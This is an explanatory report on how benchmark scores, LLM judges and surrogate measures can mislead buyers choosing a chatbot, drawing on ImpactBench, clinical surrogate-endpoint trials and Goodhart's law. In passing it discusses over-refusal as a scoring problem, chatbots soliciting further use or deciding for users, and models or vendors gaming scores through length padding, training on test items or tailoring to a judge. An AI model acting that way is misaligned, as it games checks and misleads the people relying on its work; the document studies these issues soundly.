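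Guessing can be useful, though. The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much the error harms the person who receives it. A programmer who tests every suggestion loses a few seconds when one is wrong and may save an hour when one is right, so a low penalty suits that use.

### Scores with no fixed direction

For some scores, the purpose determines even whether higher is better.

| Score | A high value is good when | A high value is bad when |
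|---|---|---|
| Engagement: how long or how often people use the model | A student keeps practising | A customer keeps returning with the same unsolved problem |
| Persuasiveness: how far people move towards the model's position | A smoker decides to quit | A voter comes to believe something false |
| Agreement with the user | The user is right | The user is wrong and about to act on it |
| Refusal rate | The requests are dangerous | The requests are harmless |

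Two teams can score the same behaviour in opposite directions. Meta's researchers trained a model that gives higher scores to replies it predicts will bring people back. ImpactBench, the benchmark of 809 behaviours, treats messages that solicit further interaction as harmful, and the ten models tested on it avoided them in only 1.7% of the relevant conversations. A tutor's "Shall we try a harder one?" and a companion's "Don't go yet" could both count as such messages. In the review by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, experts asked for a clearer distinction between long, productive use and use that interferes with well-being.

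Tests of agreement and refusal are easier to fix, because they can include both cases where the behavior is right and cases where it is wrong. A model that contradicts everybody gets full marks if the user is wrong in every test conversation, and so does a model that refuses everything if every request is dangerous. With 50 dangerous requests and 50 harmless ones, the model that always refuses gets 100% on the dangerous requests and 0% on the harmless ones. The two scores should stay separate, because a model that handles half of each kind correctly would have the same 50% average.

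Persuasiveness scores have no such simple fix. A tester can check whether the position a chatbot argues for is true, but people may reasonably object to a chatbot steering them, even towards the truth.

People's ratings won't necessarily settle whether a higher score is better, either. In one ImpactBench conversation, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra to help weigh a stable but stagnant job against an offer in another city. Terra began with a framework for comparing the two, but when the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." The benchmark counts this as a failure because Terra made the decision for the user. A real person who had asked repeatedly for a straight answer might have given that reply the highest rating. The score and the rating would then disagree, and the buyer would have to decide whether the chatbot should satisfy people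 in the moment or help them make their own decisions.

### How ImpactBench uses direction

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, at the MIT Media Lab and other institutions, marked 460 of the behaviours in ImpactBench as desirable and 349 as harmful. The LLM judge assesses only whether a behaviour occurred and is not given its label. A program then uses the label to turn the verdict into a pass or a fail, so a higher pass rate is always meant to be better.

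The published pass rates are enough to calculate what would happen without that last step. The right-hand column below shows how often each model displayed the listed behaviours, good or bad.

| Model | Desirable behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided | Any listed behaviour shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.1% | 68.4% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.5% | 59.8% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.5% | 49.9% | 61% |
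| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2% | 29.8% | 64% |

Terra is the best of the ten models on both halves of the benchmark, and DeepSeek V4 Flash is the worst on both. But on the undirected count, which ignores whether a behaviour is harmful, DeepSeek comes first and Terra ninth. This count puts about 40 of the 45 pairs of models in the opposite order from their overall pass rates, nearly reversing the ranking without any change in the models' behaviour.

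Across all ten models, the pass rate was 68.7% for desirable behaviours and 53.1% for harmful ones. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 points on harmful behaviours and 15.9 points on desirable ones. The order of the models was almost identical for both kinds of behaviour, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. A buyer who looked only at desirable behaviours would therefore get nearly the right order but would badly underestimate how much the choice of model matters.

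The gap between 68.7% and 53.1% doesn't prove that avoiding harm is harder for models than doing good, because the two halves test different behaviours. The simulated users also had instructions to provoke failures and to try new tactics if the model resisted, so ordinary users would presumably see fewer failures.

Two hypothetical models show why the benchmark needs both halves. A model that never wrote anything would pass virtually all the tests for harmful behaviour, where Terra passed 68.4%. It would therefore pass about 43% of the whole benchmark, compared with 47% for DeepSeek. A model that displayed every behaviour on the list would pass 57% overall, a higher score than three of the ten real models got.

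The overall ranking also hides differences between subjects. The researchers compared the ranking on each of the 26 component benchmarks with the ranking on the others. For desirable behaviours, the median correlation was 0.73, but the financial benchmark had a correlation of −0.57. Gemma 4 31B and GLM-5.2, which came eighth and ninth overall on desirable behaviour, did best on the financial benchmark, with 34 passes each in 54 conversations, compared with 29 for Terra.

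A bank should be cautious about acting on that reversal. A lead of five conversations is small, the benchmark has only nine desirable behaviours, and the lowest of 26 correlations is probably low partly by chance. The models' order on harmful financial behaviours was much closer to the usual one, with Terra avoiding them 86% of the time, Gemma 67% and GLM-5.2 56%. A bank that chose Gemma for its lead on desirable behaviour would get a chatbot that behaved harmfully more than twice as often as Terra.

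The choice of components also affects the top of the ranking. Terra led GPT-5.6 Luna by 0.2 points on desirable behaviours, with a 95% interval from −1.3 to 1.7. Leaving out either KORA, a benchmark on risks to children, or a Stanford list of chatbot harms puts Luna ahead. On harmful behaviours, Terra stays ahead of Luna whichever component is left out, but Luna drops from second to fourth if every component counts equally instead of in proportion to its size.

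One component tests whether a model intrudes on the user's own planning. All ten models failed it in every conversation, so it can't rank them on harmful behaviour. The models may all share this fault, but the researchers suspect that the criteria or the judge may be wrong and want to check both first.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues write that ImpactBench measures "behavioral proxies for human impact, not downstream outcomes themselves". A model can pass a test of supporting people's independence without making anyone more independent. The judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, which is evidence about its verdicts on single conversations. Those experts read transcripts of conversations with no real user, so they could not check what happened to anyone afterward.

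### Judges that reward length and style

An LLM judge can reward features unrelated to whether an answer is right. Known biases include a preference for longer answers, certain writing styles and answers by the judge's own model. Remeli and Hardt, in *Correct Looks Better*, tested how much such biases affect rankings. They had five LLM judges choose the better of two models' answers on five benchmarks with known answers, without telling the judges which was correct. They then ranked 10 to 27 models by these choices and compared the result with a ranking by accuracy.

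The rankings agreed well, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79, and correcting for style and self-preference made little difference. But in 60% of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, and in those cases the judges relied on superficial cues. Runaway repetition then shifted the probability that a judge preferred one answer over the other from 0.81 to 0.29. When exactly one answer was correct, repetition had no effect.

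An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Two chatbots, one wordy and one concise, answer 100 questions. On 60 of them, both are right or both are wrong, and the judge prefers the wordy chatbot 60% of the time, which gives it 36 wins to the concise chatbot's 24. On the other 40, only one chatbot is right, and the judge always picks it. If the concise chatbot is right on 30 of those 40, it wins overall by 54 to 46. If it is right on only 22, it loses by 46 to 54, even though it is more accurate than the wordy one.

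Style is therefore most likely to change the order of models that are close in quality, as those on a buyer's shortlist tend to be. A high tau over 27 models of very different strength is little evidence that the top three are in the right order. Superficial cues do have some value, though. Comparisons in which both answers were right or both were wrong produced a ranking with a tau of 0.68, perhaps because weak models also tend to write badly.

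Accuracy counts both "I don't know" and a confident wrong answer as incorrect. The study used accuracy as its standard, so it can't show whether the judges have the same fault. The judges settled such comparisons by appearance, and a confident wrong answer may well look better. Support replies are harder to judge than exam answers because many tickets have several acceptable answers, which leaves more room for style to decide between them. The company can check whether length affected the ranking by recalculating it using only pairs of replies of similar length. If the order changes, it probably did.

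### Safety scores that track capability

A higher score can also reflect a real improvement, but in something other than what the benchmark is named for. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. They measured general capability using the one combination of results across many benchmarks that accounts for most of the differences between models. This measure largely explained how models differed on many of the safety benchmarks.

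On a safety benchmark where larger models score higher, a developer could report progress every time it trained a larger model, without doing any work on safety. A buyer who averaged the safety score with an accuracy score would mostly be counting capability twice. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers prioritize measures that don't rise with scale.

Their finding doesn't make those scores false. If more capable models really do give fewer dangerous answers, customers benefit whatever the cause. Nor does a weak correlation with capability make a safety score good, since random numbers would have one too. The practical test is to compare models of similar capability and see whether their safety scores still reflect differences that people would recognise.

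Some scores of 2026 models don't simply follow capability. A tiny model had a hallucination rate of 1%, while the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 92%. According to OpenAI, small models can do well on this measure because a model with no ability in Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while one with a little ability has to estimate how reliable its answer would be. Claude Opus 5 also did worse than Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet 5 on both halves of ImpactBench. Two models from one company are weak evidence, though, and the models at the bottom of the ImpactBench ranking may be there partly because they are less capable.

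### Disputed directions and the case for one score

Someone has to decide which behaviours are good, and experts don't always agree. For four ImpactBench criteria, four or five experts each marked the same nine conversations as a pass, a borderline case or a fail. Pairs of experts gave the same mark 73% of the time on whether the model corrected a false sense of intimacy, but only 44% on whether it taught step by step. Beyond what chance would produce, the experts barely agreed about teaching (a coefficient of 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement).

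These figures show disagreement about whether a conversation met a criterion, which is possible even among people who agree on what is desirable. Some experts also questioned in their comments whether a feeling of intimacy with an AI is always harmful, and a company that sells AI companions and a children's charity would probably answer differently. If a benchmark classes a behaviour as desirable or undesirable for everyone, its scores reflect one side of such a dispute. With 809 behaviours, a single disputed one rarely matters. But Terra's 0.2-point lead over Luna on desirable behaviours amounts to five or six conversations out of 2,760, and each behaviour supplies six, so one disputed behaviour could account for the whole lead.

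There is still a good case for one overall score. The company can only buy one chatbot, so it has to weigh the results somehow, and a published formula is easier to criticise than a manager's impression of 14 charts. The correlation of 0.94 between the two halves of ImpactBench also suggests that a single number loses little information when the models differ widely. On that benchmark, Terra would be a better choice than DeepSeek V4 Flash under almost any weighting.

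The case for choosing by the overall score is weaker when the leading models are close and the buyer has a particular use in mind. ImpactBench's public site gives Luna a B− overall and Claude Sonnet 5 a C+, but for promoting learning it gives Luna an F and Sonnet a D−. A tutoring company that chose between them by the overall grade would pick Luna, despite its lower grade for promoting learning.

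## What must hold for choosing by a score to work

The company with the support chatbot has widened its search to ten models. It wants the one that resolves the most customers' problems, but it has only the automated scores. Its gain from choosing the top scorer depends on r, the correlation between score and resolution rate across models. The favourable case, which is also the easiest to calculate, is when score and resolution rate are jointly normal. Each then follows a bell curve, and plotting one against the other gives an oval cloud of models around a straight line.

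If the company draws two models at random from that cloud, the one with the higher score also has the higher resolution rate with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where arcsin is in radians. This is the expected pairwise accuracy. At r = 0.9 it is 86%, so even a correlation that high leaves one pair in seven in the wrong order.

When score and outcome are both measured in standard deviations from their averages, a model whose score is z above average has an expected outcome r × z above average, where r is the correlation between score and outcome. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A buyer choosing among ten models would therefore gain 1.54 on average if they could see the outcomes, and r × 1.54 if they could see only the scores. For any number of models, choosing the top scorer brings, on average, r times the gain of choosing the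 model with the best outcome.

The table below applies this to ten models drawn from a population whose resolution rates average 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

| Correlation | Chance that the better scorer of two is truly better | Average gain from the top scorer of ten | Its average resolution rate | Chance that it is below 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect choice) | 100% | 1.54 | 67.7% | 0.1% |
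| 0.9 | 86% | 1.38 | 66.9% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.77 | 63.8% | 20% |
| −0.5 | 33% | −0.77 | 56.2% | 80% |

A mediocre score is still worth using if the alternative is to pick at random. At r = 0.5, the company gets half the possible gain for almost no money, though one time in five it picks a model that is worse than average. At r = −0.5, it loses as much as it would have gained at r = 0.5, and considering more candidates makes the loss bigger. With 100 candidates, the top scorer's average resolution rate would be 66.3% at r = 0.5 and 53.7% at r = −0.5.

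These figures assume, among other things, that the ten candidates resemble the models used to measure r. A shortlist usually doesn't, because its models have more similar scores. If r is 0.9 across the whole market, but the shortlist's scores are spread only a quarter as widely, the correlation within the shortlist is about 0.46. It drops because the models cover a much shorter stretch of the trend line but are scattered just as widely around it.

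Another assumption is that r is the score's correlation with the intended outcome. Usually only its correlation with people's ratings is known, and a score that correlates with ratings may not correlate with the outcome, even if the ratings do. If the score correlates with ratings at 0.9, and ratings correlate with the outcome at 0.9, the correlation between score and outcome can be anywhere from 0.62 to 1. If both known correlations are 0.7, it can be zero.

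The bell-curve assumption matters most at the top of the ranking. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a score as the true goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, choosing high scores still selects good outcomes, though less efficiently than the scores suggest. But if extreme values are more common in the errors than in the goal (specifically, if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail), score and goal become negatively correlated among the highest scorers. For example, nine models trained without the test questions might score between 55 and 75, while a tenth scores 97 because its training data included them, so anyone choosing the top scorer would pick the tenth.

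### Why a correlate can fail as a surrogate

The formulas above apply to choosing among existing models, not to changing a model. Medicine has a grim example of the difference. Heart attack survivors who have many premature heartbeats are at higher risk of sudden death, so it was reasonable to hope that drugs which suppress those beats would save lives. To test this, the investigators in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) first gave patients a drug and checked whether it suppressed the premature beats. It did for 1,727 of the 2,309 patients recruited by March 1989, and the investigators randomly assigned those patients to a drug or a placebo.

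The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months of follow-up. Of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, two of the trial's three drugs, 56 died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on matching placebos (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Every patient in the comparison had already improved on the surrogate measure while taking a drug, so measuring heartbeats more carefully would not have revealed the danger.

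A change can improve a surrogate and still make the outcome worse, even when better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and it can arise in several ways.

The change may affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) gives the example of hormone replacement therapy, which lowers cholesterol. People with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease, but a randomised trial found that the therapy increased heart disease, presumably through some other effect such as clotting. Similarly, a new version of a chatbot might score higher because its answers are more thorough, but lose customers because it takes twenty seconds to reply.

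A third factor, such as how simple a ticket is, may also produce the correlation. Simple tickets get high-graded replies and are easy to resolve, so grade and resolution would be correlated in the company's records even if higher-graded replies helped nobody.

Averages can hide a third problem: the score may rise for customers whose outcomes don't depend on better replies. For example, a new version's grades might rise by 10 points on 80 easy tickets that any chatbot would resolve, and fall by 10 points on 20 hard tickets where the outcome depends on the quality of the reply. The average grade would rise by 6 points, but fewer customers would get their problem solved.

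A better result on a surrogate may also fail to lead to a better outcome because people respond to the surrogate. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) consider this arguably the most important cause. If a first treatment for breast cancer leaves some tumour behind, doctors may follow it with more aggressive therapy, which can make up for a weaker first treatment. Support desks do something similar when human agents take over the conversations that look worst. A chatbot with lower grades could then have just as many satisfied customers as one with higher grades.

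Choosing by a score can make outcomes worse even when, within each version, the score correlates perfectly with the chance of a good outcome. Suppose a customer's chance of resolution equals the grade of the reply under the old chatbot, but is 0.8 times the grade under the new one, perhaps because the new one sounds surer than it should. If the average grade rises from 60 to 70, the resolution rate falls from 60% to 56%.

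Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a criterion strict enough to exclude such cases. A surrogate, by this definition, is a measure for which a test of "the treatments don't differ" is also a valid test of "the treatments don't differ in the true outcome". In practice this comes down to two conditions:

1. Among people with the same surrogate readings so far, the rate of the true outcome is the same whichever treatment they had.
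2. The surrogate readings carry some information about the true outcome.

The example with the two chatbots fails the first condition because a reply graded 70 has a 70% chance of resolution if it comes from the old version and 56% if it comes from the new one. When the condition holds, the lines for the two versions coincide, and the outcome can differ between versions only if the surrogate does too. Inferring a better outcome from a better surrogate also requires ruling out effects that cancel exactly.

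Prentice's discussion of breast cancer screening shows how hard the first condition is to meet. Researchers wanted to use diagnoses of advanced cancer as the outcome instead of deaths. Women without such a diagnosis would need to have the same risk of death whether or not they had been screened, so the definition of "advanced" must be broad enough to include nearly all dangerous tumours. The same would have to be true of women with the diagnosis, so the definition must also be narrow enough that screening no longer affects their chances. These requirements conflict, and a company that defines a "good reply" for its judge has the same difficulty.

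A surrogate is also valid only for the treatments under comparison. Prentice notes that blood pressure might work as a surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Cholesterol works for statins, which reduce both cholesterol and heart attacks, but not for hormone therapy. Likewise, a score that has proved reliable for comparing prompts may not be for comparing models.

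Prentice's criteria are still important as ideas, but according to Buyse and colleagues they have not led to convincing claims that any particular measure is a surrogate. Researchers now also look for trial-level surrogacy, where effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome across many randomised trials. They usually measure it with R², the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that effects on the surrogate can predict.

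A measure can predict how individual patients fare without predicting how much a treatment helps them. In breast cancer, patients whose tumour disappears completely after drug treatment before surgery have 0.44 times the rate of relapse and similar events that other patients have. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on tumour disappearance barely predicted its effect on such events, with an R² of 0.03. For drugs given after surgery against one type of breast cancer, survival without relapse predicted overall survival with an R² of 0.85, in 8 trials with 21,480 patients. Using that surrogate might halve the wait for a result, since it takes about 6 years for a fifth of these patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for a fifth to die.

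Even an excellent surrogate can go out of date. In advanced bowel cancer, the time until the disease progressed predicted survival with an R² of 0.98 across ten trials, when few drugs were available after progression. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that better treatments after progression may weaken the link. Evidence about a chatbot score could go out of date in the same way if, for example, the company changes when its human agents step in.

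### From past changes to a decision

Schultzberg treats each change to a product as a trial and proves that a score can satisfy Prentice's condition without having trial-level surrogacy, and vice versa.

A score can meet Prentice's condition and still be useless for decisions. Suppose that in a series of experiments, each new version raises the score by either 1 or 2 points, and within each experiment the change affects customers only through the score, as Prentice requires. In half the experiments a higher score helps customers and the outcome rises by 1. In the other half it harms them and the outcome falls by 1. The size of the effect on the outcome is the same whether the score rose by 1 or 2 points. Someone who knows the effect on the score still has a 50% chance of being wrong about the direction of the outcome.

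Prentice's condition can fail even when a team can perfectly predict every change's average effect on the outcome from the score. This happens when each change moves the average score and the average outcome by the same amount, but individual customers' scores and outcomes also vary for unrelated reasons. Two customers with the same score then have different expected outcomes if they used different versions.

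The team therefore needs a log of past changes, and the figures in the log are noisy. In Schultzberg's running example, the true effects on the score vary across changes with a variance of 4, and the limited number of test tickets adds a variance of 1. So 4/5, or 0.8, of the observed variation is real. For the outcome, A/B tests add as much noise as there is real variation, so the share is 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the log shows only

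0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A team that treated 0.24 as the true value might discard a useful score. Since the team knows roughly how noisy its measurements are, it can subtract the noise variance from the observed variances (5 − 1 = 4 for the score, 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09 for the outcome) and recover 0.6.

This correction works only if the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. If the judge grades the same conversations in which the company measures resolution, a lucky batch of customers raises both figures. In Schultzberg's simulations, an error correlation of 0.5 made an R² of 0.6 look like 0.98. Using logs that contain only changes that passed an earlier check on the score can also distort the corrected estimate, which was a perfect 1 in one example.

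With the corrected figures, the team can calculate how likely a new change is to do no good. In the running example, the average past change raised the score by 0.5 points and the resolution rate by 0.05 points. For a new change that raises the measured score by x points, the predicted effect on resolution is

0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

and the true effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22 points. If the team will accept at most a 10% chance of being wrong, the decisions look like this:

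| Measured change in score | Predicted change in resolution | Chance of no improvement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 points | +0.38 points | 4% | Ship |
| +2 points | +0.19 points | 19% | Run an A/B test |
| 0 | 0.00 points | 49% | Run an A/B test |
| −4 points | −0.37 points | 96% | Drop ("kill") |

The exact limits are +2.94 points for shipping a change and −3.02 for dropping it. About 14% of changes are above the upper limit and 6% are below the lower one, so four in five still need a test with real customers. Even with an R² of 0.9 (a correlation of about 0.95), more than half of all changes would still need a test, because most changes have small effects whose direction is hard to predict. In headline experiments from the website Upworthy, every change needed a test under the fitted rule.

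The team has to estimate these limits from its log, which adds another source of error. Schultzberg simulated many logs of 200 past changes and set a 5% limit on the share of shipped changes that do no good. The share averaged 3%, but 13% of the logs produced a rule that exceeded the limit. With logs of 100 past changes, that figure rose to 20%.

Mixing different types of change in one log is more dangerous. Suppose prompt edits mostly lower both score and outcome, model replacements mostly raise both, and the score doesn't predict the outcome within either type. The combined log can still have an R² of 0.81 because the two types differ on average. In a simulation with one predictable type and one unpredictable type, Schultzberg applied the combined rule to the unpredictable type. At most 5% of shipped changes were supposed to do no good under this rule, but the real figure was 10.6%. Evidence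 from years of prompt edits may therefore be a poor guide for a company replacing its model.

Once the company starts using the rule, it stops collecting some of the evidence that justified the rule. In the running example, it measures outcomes only for changes that score between −3.02 and +2.94 points. If large gains in score stop helping customers, for example because developers have learned to tailor their work to the judge, the failures will mostly be among changes the company doesn't test.

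The remedy is to A/B test a random sample of the changes that the rule would otherwise ship without a test. Schultzberg simulated a company's product with 150 proposed changes per round, in which score gains beyond 2 points suddenly became counterproductive. Without such audits, the company kept shipping about 19 changes a round, of which 31% did no good, although the rule was supposed to limit that share to 10%. The company detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs by monitoring its ordinary A/B tests, but in 96% of runs when it audited 40% of the changes it would have shipped, typically within three or four rounds. The audits need not delay a launch, because the company can keep a small share of customers on the old version while everyone else gets the new one.

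### A judge whose errors differ between versions

So far the noise in the score has been random, and more test tickets would reduce it. An LLM judge can also make systematic errors. Two numbers summarise them: sensitivity, the share of good replies that the judge passes, and specificity, the share of bad replies that it fails. The pass rate is then

sensitivity × share of good replies + (1 − specificity) × share of bad replies

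A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 passes 95% of good replies and 10% of bad ones. If the current chatbot gives good replies to 60% of tickets, its pass rate is 0.95 × 60% + 0.10 × 40% = 61%.

The new version is slightly worse, with 58% good replies, but its bad replies are more polished and the judge wrongly passes them more often, with a specificity of only 0.70. The new version's pass rate is 0.95 × 58% + 0.30 × 42% = 67.7%. The company would see the pass rate rise by nearly 7 points, although the share of good replies fell by 2 points.

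The judge's errors would have been harmless if they had been the same for both versions. If specificity had been 0.90 for both, the new version would have scored 59.3%, a loss of 1.7 points. Equal errors multiply every true difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.85, which shrinks the difference but keeps its direction. A fairly inaccurate judge can therefore still be useful for decisions, as long as it is equally inaccurate about every candidate.

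Errors of this kind can also hide a real improvement. In Schultzberg's example, a change raises the share of good replies by 2 points, but the judge's sensitivity is 3 points lower for the new version's style, so the measured share falls by 0.25 points. In either case, grading more tickets only makes the company more confident of the wrong answer.

To detect the problem, people need to label replies from both versions as good or bad. The company can then estimate the judge's error rates separately for each version and work backwards:

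share of good replies = (pass rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the new version, the correction gives (0.677 − 0.30)/0.65 = 58%, which is the true figure. If people label about 240 of the new version's replies, around 100 will be bad, enough to show that the judge's specificity has dropped from 0.90 to about 0.70. But uncertainty in the specificity estimate would still give the corrected 58% a margin of about 6 points either way, too wide to settle a 2-point difference. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use a small trusted sample similarly and check the correction separately for each candidate.

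### Four ways that pressure on a score breaks it

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens when someone selects or optimises by a proxy, a measure that stands in for the real goal.

| Form | What goes wrong | Example from model choice |
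|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects errors in the score | The top scorer of 40 models owes part of its lead to lucky guesses |
| Extremal | The highest scores are outside the range in which the score was known to work | Longer replies helped customers up to 200 words, and the winner writes 900 |
| Causal | Someone raises the score in a way that doesn't affect the goal | Good replies often link to a help page, so a developer makes the chatbot add a link to every reply |
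| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the choice of score | A vendor trains its model on the benchmark that buyers use |

Every imperfect score has regressional error, but this is the mildest form. It is why the top scorer of ten brought r times the perfect gain in the opening example. If half the variation in scores is noise, a model that scores 10 points above average is probably only about 5 points better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form as seemingly the easiest to beat, because a buyer can discount high scores in proportion to their noise. The company can also retest its finalists on new tickets, where the luck from the first test won't repeat.

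Discounting doesn't help with the extremal form, because data from ordinary models can't show what happens beyond their range. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. A simple formula may fit well in the middle and badly at the edges, or the relationship itself may be different there, as the link between height and wind speed changes above a certain layer of the atmosphere. Schultzberg's rule for shipping changes could fail in either way. It assumes a straight line, so it gives more confidence in a change as the gain in score grows, even when no past change had a gain that large. It would be safer to treat a record score as a reason to test the change with customers.

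The causal form explains why a pattern among existing models can disappear when developers act on it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a model trained to predict quality may learn to reward length. Selecting answers by its predictions then produces longer answers that are no better. The earlier padding test, which lengthens replies without adding information, can detect this before launch.

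In the adversarial form, the other party can use any of the first three mechanisms on purpose, even without malice. Manheim and Garrabrant recount a story, possibly a legend, in which a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. A vendor paid for high scores has a similar incentive. Keeping the test tickets private stops vendors from training on them, but a vendor that knows which judge the company uses can still train its model to write answers that judge scores highly.

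## Studies that compare scores with people's ratings

Most evidence on whether automated scores rank models as people do comes from studies that collect people's ratings or choices, because these are the cheapest human measures. The studies below differ greatly in how many models they cover and what their raters judged, and both affect how much a buyer can rely on the results.

### Four Llama models and 160 benchmarks

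Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, compared 160 benchmark scores with the judgments of 2,104 paid annotators. They tested four chat models from Meta's Llama 2 family, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). For each of 11,291 single prompts and 2,081 longer conversations, at least three annotators compared the Llama model's replies with those of GPT-3.5 on a seven-point scale. Averaging these judgments by topic gave the researchers 55 human measures of each model.

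Most benchmarks correlated positively with most of the human measures. Two measures, for help with language and for open-ended questions, had no clear relation to most benchmarks. On three other kinds of prompt (adversarial dishonesty, adversarial harmfulness and safety), the models with higher benchmark scores tended to do worse against GPT-3.5.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to provoke into bad behaviour, or that safety benchmarks may be poor. The second explanation fits less well, because the reversal appears with ordinary benchmarks, most of which don't measure safety. The larger models may also have refused more often. Annotators recorded which reply they preferred, and they can prefer another reply to a safe refusal.

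The researchers compared 160 benchmarks with 55 human measures, which gave 8,800 correlations, but each correlation rests on only four models. Two unrelated rankings of four models match perfectly 1 time in 24, and are exactly reversed just as often. The 160 benchmarks are also not independent tests. If nearly all of them rank the four models by size, a human measure that happens to fall as size increases will correlate negatively with nearly all of them. If all 55 human measures were pure noise, about two would exactly reverse the order of size. The three reversed measures all concern hostile or risky prompts, which makes chance a less likely explanation than if they had concerned unrelated topics. But they are so closely related that they hardly count as three separate findings.

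The small number of models also limits what the table of correlations can show. Once the average is subtracted from any measure of four models, only three numbers are free to vary, so even a table of correlations between random scores would have at most three dimensions. The researchers found that three dimensions account for their whole table, and they interpret these as a general ability and some subtler factors, including one for safety, but having only four models is enough to produce this result.

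Schaeffer and colleagues then fitted a formula to three of the four models and used it to predict people's judgments of the remaining one from its benchmark scores. The predictions were close, but when the remaining model is one of the two middle sizes, a guess halfway between its neighbours would probably be close too. Also, with about 150 benchmark scores and only three models, countless formulas fit perfectly. The researchers themselves warn against reading too much into the result.

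The study is reasonable evidence that a much larger model from the same family usually does better both on benchmarks and in conversation. That doesn't help the support company much, since its candidates come from different vendors and may be similar in size. The company would also be unwise to adopt whichever benchmark agreed best with the annotators, since about seven of 160 random rankings would match people's order perfectly.

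### Good rankings from unreliable single verdicts

A score can rank models well even if it is often wrong about single outputs. In *HandWorldBench*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models that generate videos of hands handling objects, for example wiping a surface or putting a ball in a bowl. Their automated score combines 17 measurements, some from image-analysis programs and some from a language model that checks whether the action happened. For the human measure, 153 participants watched pairs of videos made for the same task and chose the better one overall and on each of six qualities.

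The ranking of the eleven models by score and the ranking by people's choices had a Spearman's rho of 0.964. Swapping four pairs of neighbouring models in one ranking would produce that figure. On single pairs of videos, the score and people chose the same video only 81.7% of the time, even when pairs that people called equal were left out.

Averaging explains how both figures can be true. Suppose people prefer model A's video to model B's on 70% of tasks, and the score agrees with them 80% of the time, whichever model they prefer. The score is then higher for A on

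0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%

of tasks. Over 75 tasks, the number behind the overall ranking in *HandWorldBench*, A would win the majority about 98% of the time. If people prefer A on only 52% of tasks, the score is higher for A on 51.2% of them, and A would win the majority only about 58% of the time. Averaging therefore rescues clear differences between models but not small ones, and it works only if the errors don't favour one of the models.

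The score agreed with people more often when two videos' scores were further apart. For overall performance, agreement rose modestly, from 79.6% in the half of the pairs with the smaller gaps to 83.9% in the other half. For temporal coherence, which covers whether changes to an object happen and last, it rose from 73.7% to 88.9%.

Most of that larger rise comes from ties. In 394 of the 1,146 small-gap comparisons, the two videos had the same automated score, and the researchers counted each tie as half an agreement. Without the ties, agreement in the small-gap group would be about 86%. Equal scores therefore give a buyer no basis for choosing between two videos, but a big lead on a single output is only slightly more reliable than a small one.

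The rho of 0.964 has a 95% interval from 0.791 to 0.991, calculated by resampling the tasks. The researchers stored the responses without participant identifiers, so they can't resample participants to see how much the ranking depends on who took part.

People's choices also depended on which question they were asked. Among pairs with a clear human preference on both visual quality and overall performance, people preferred a different video on each question 38.7% of the time. A score that perfectly matched their preferences on visual quality would therefore often pick the video they liked less overall.

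### A score that finds the favourite and little else

*UXBENCH* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as reviewers of websites. Each model clicked through 41 test sites, such as a booking page or a dashboard, and reported what would confuse or frustrate users. The same coding agent then used each report to repair the site. GPT-5.4-Mini graded the sites from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including navigation and recovery from errors, and the automated score is how much the grade rose after the repair. Six people with design experience rated the repaired sites on the same qualities, without knowing which model had written the report.

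| Model | Rise in automated grade | Rank by score | Rank by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.216 | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.205 | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.174 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.172 | 4 | 3.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.171 | 5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.162 | 6 | 7 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 0.148 | 7 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.136 | 8 | 5 |

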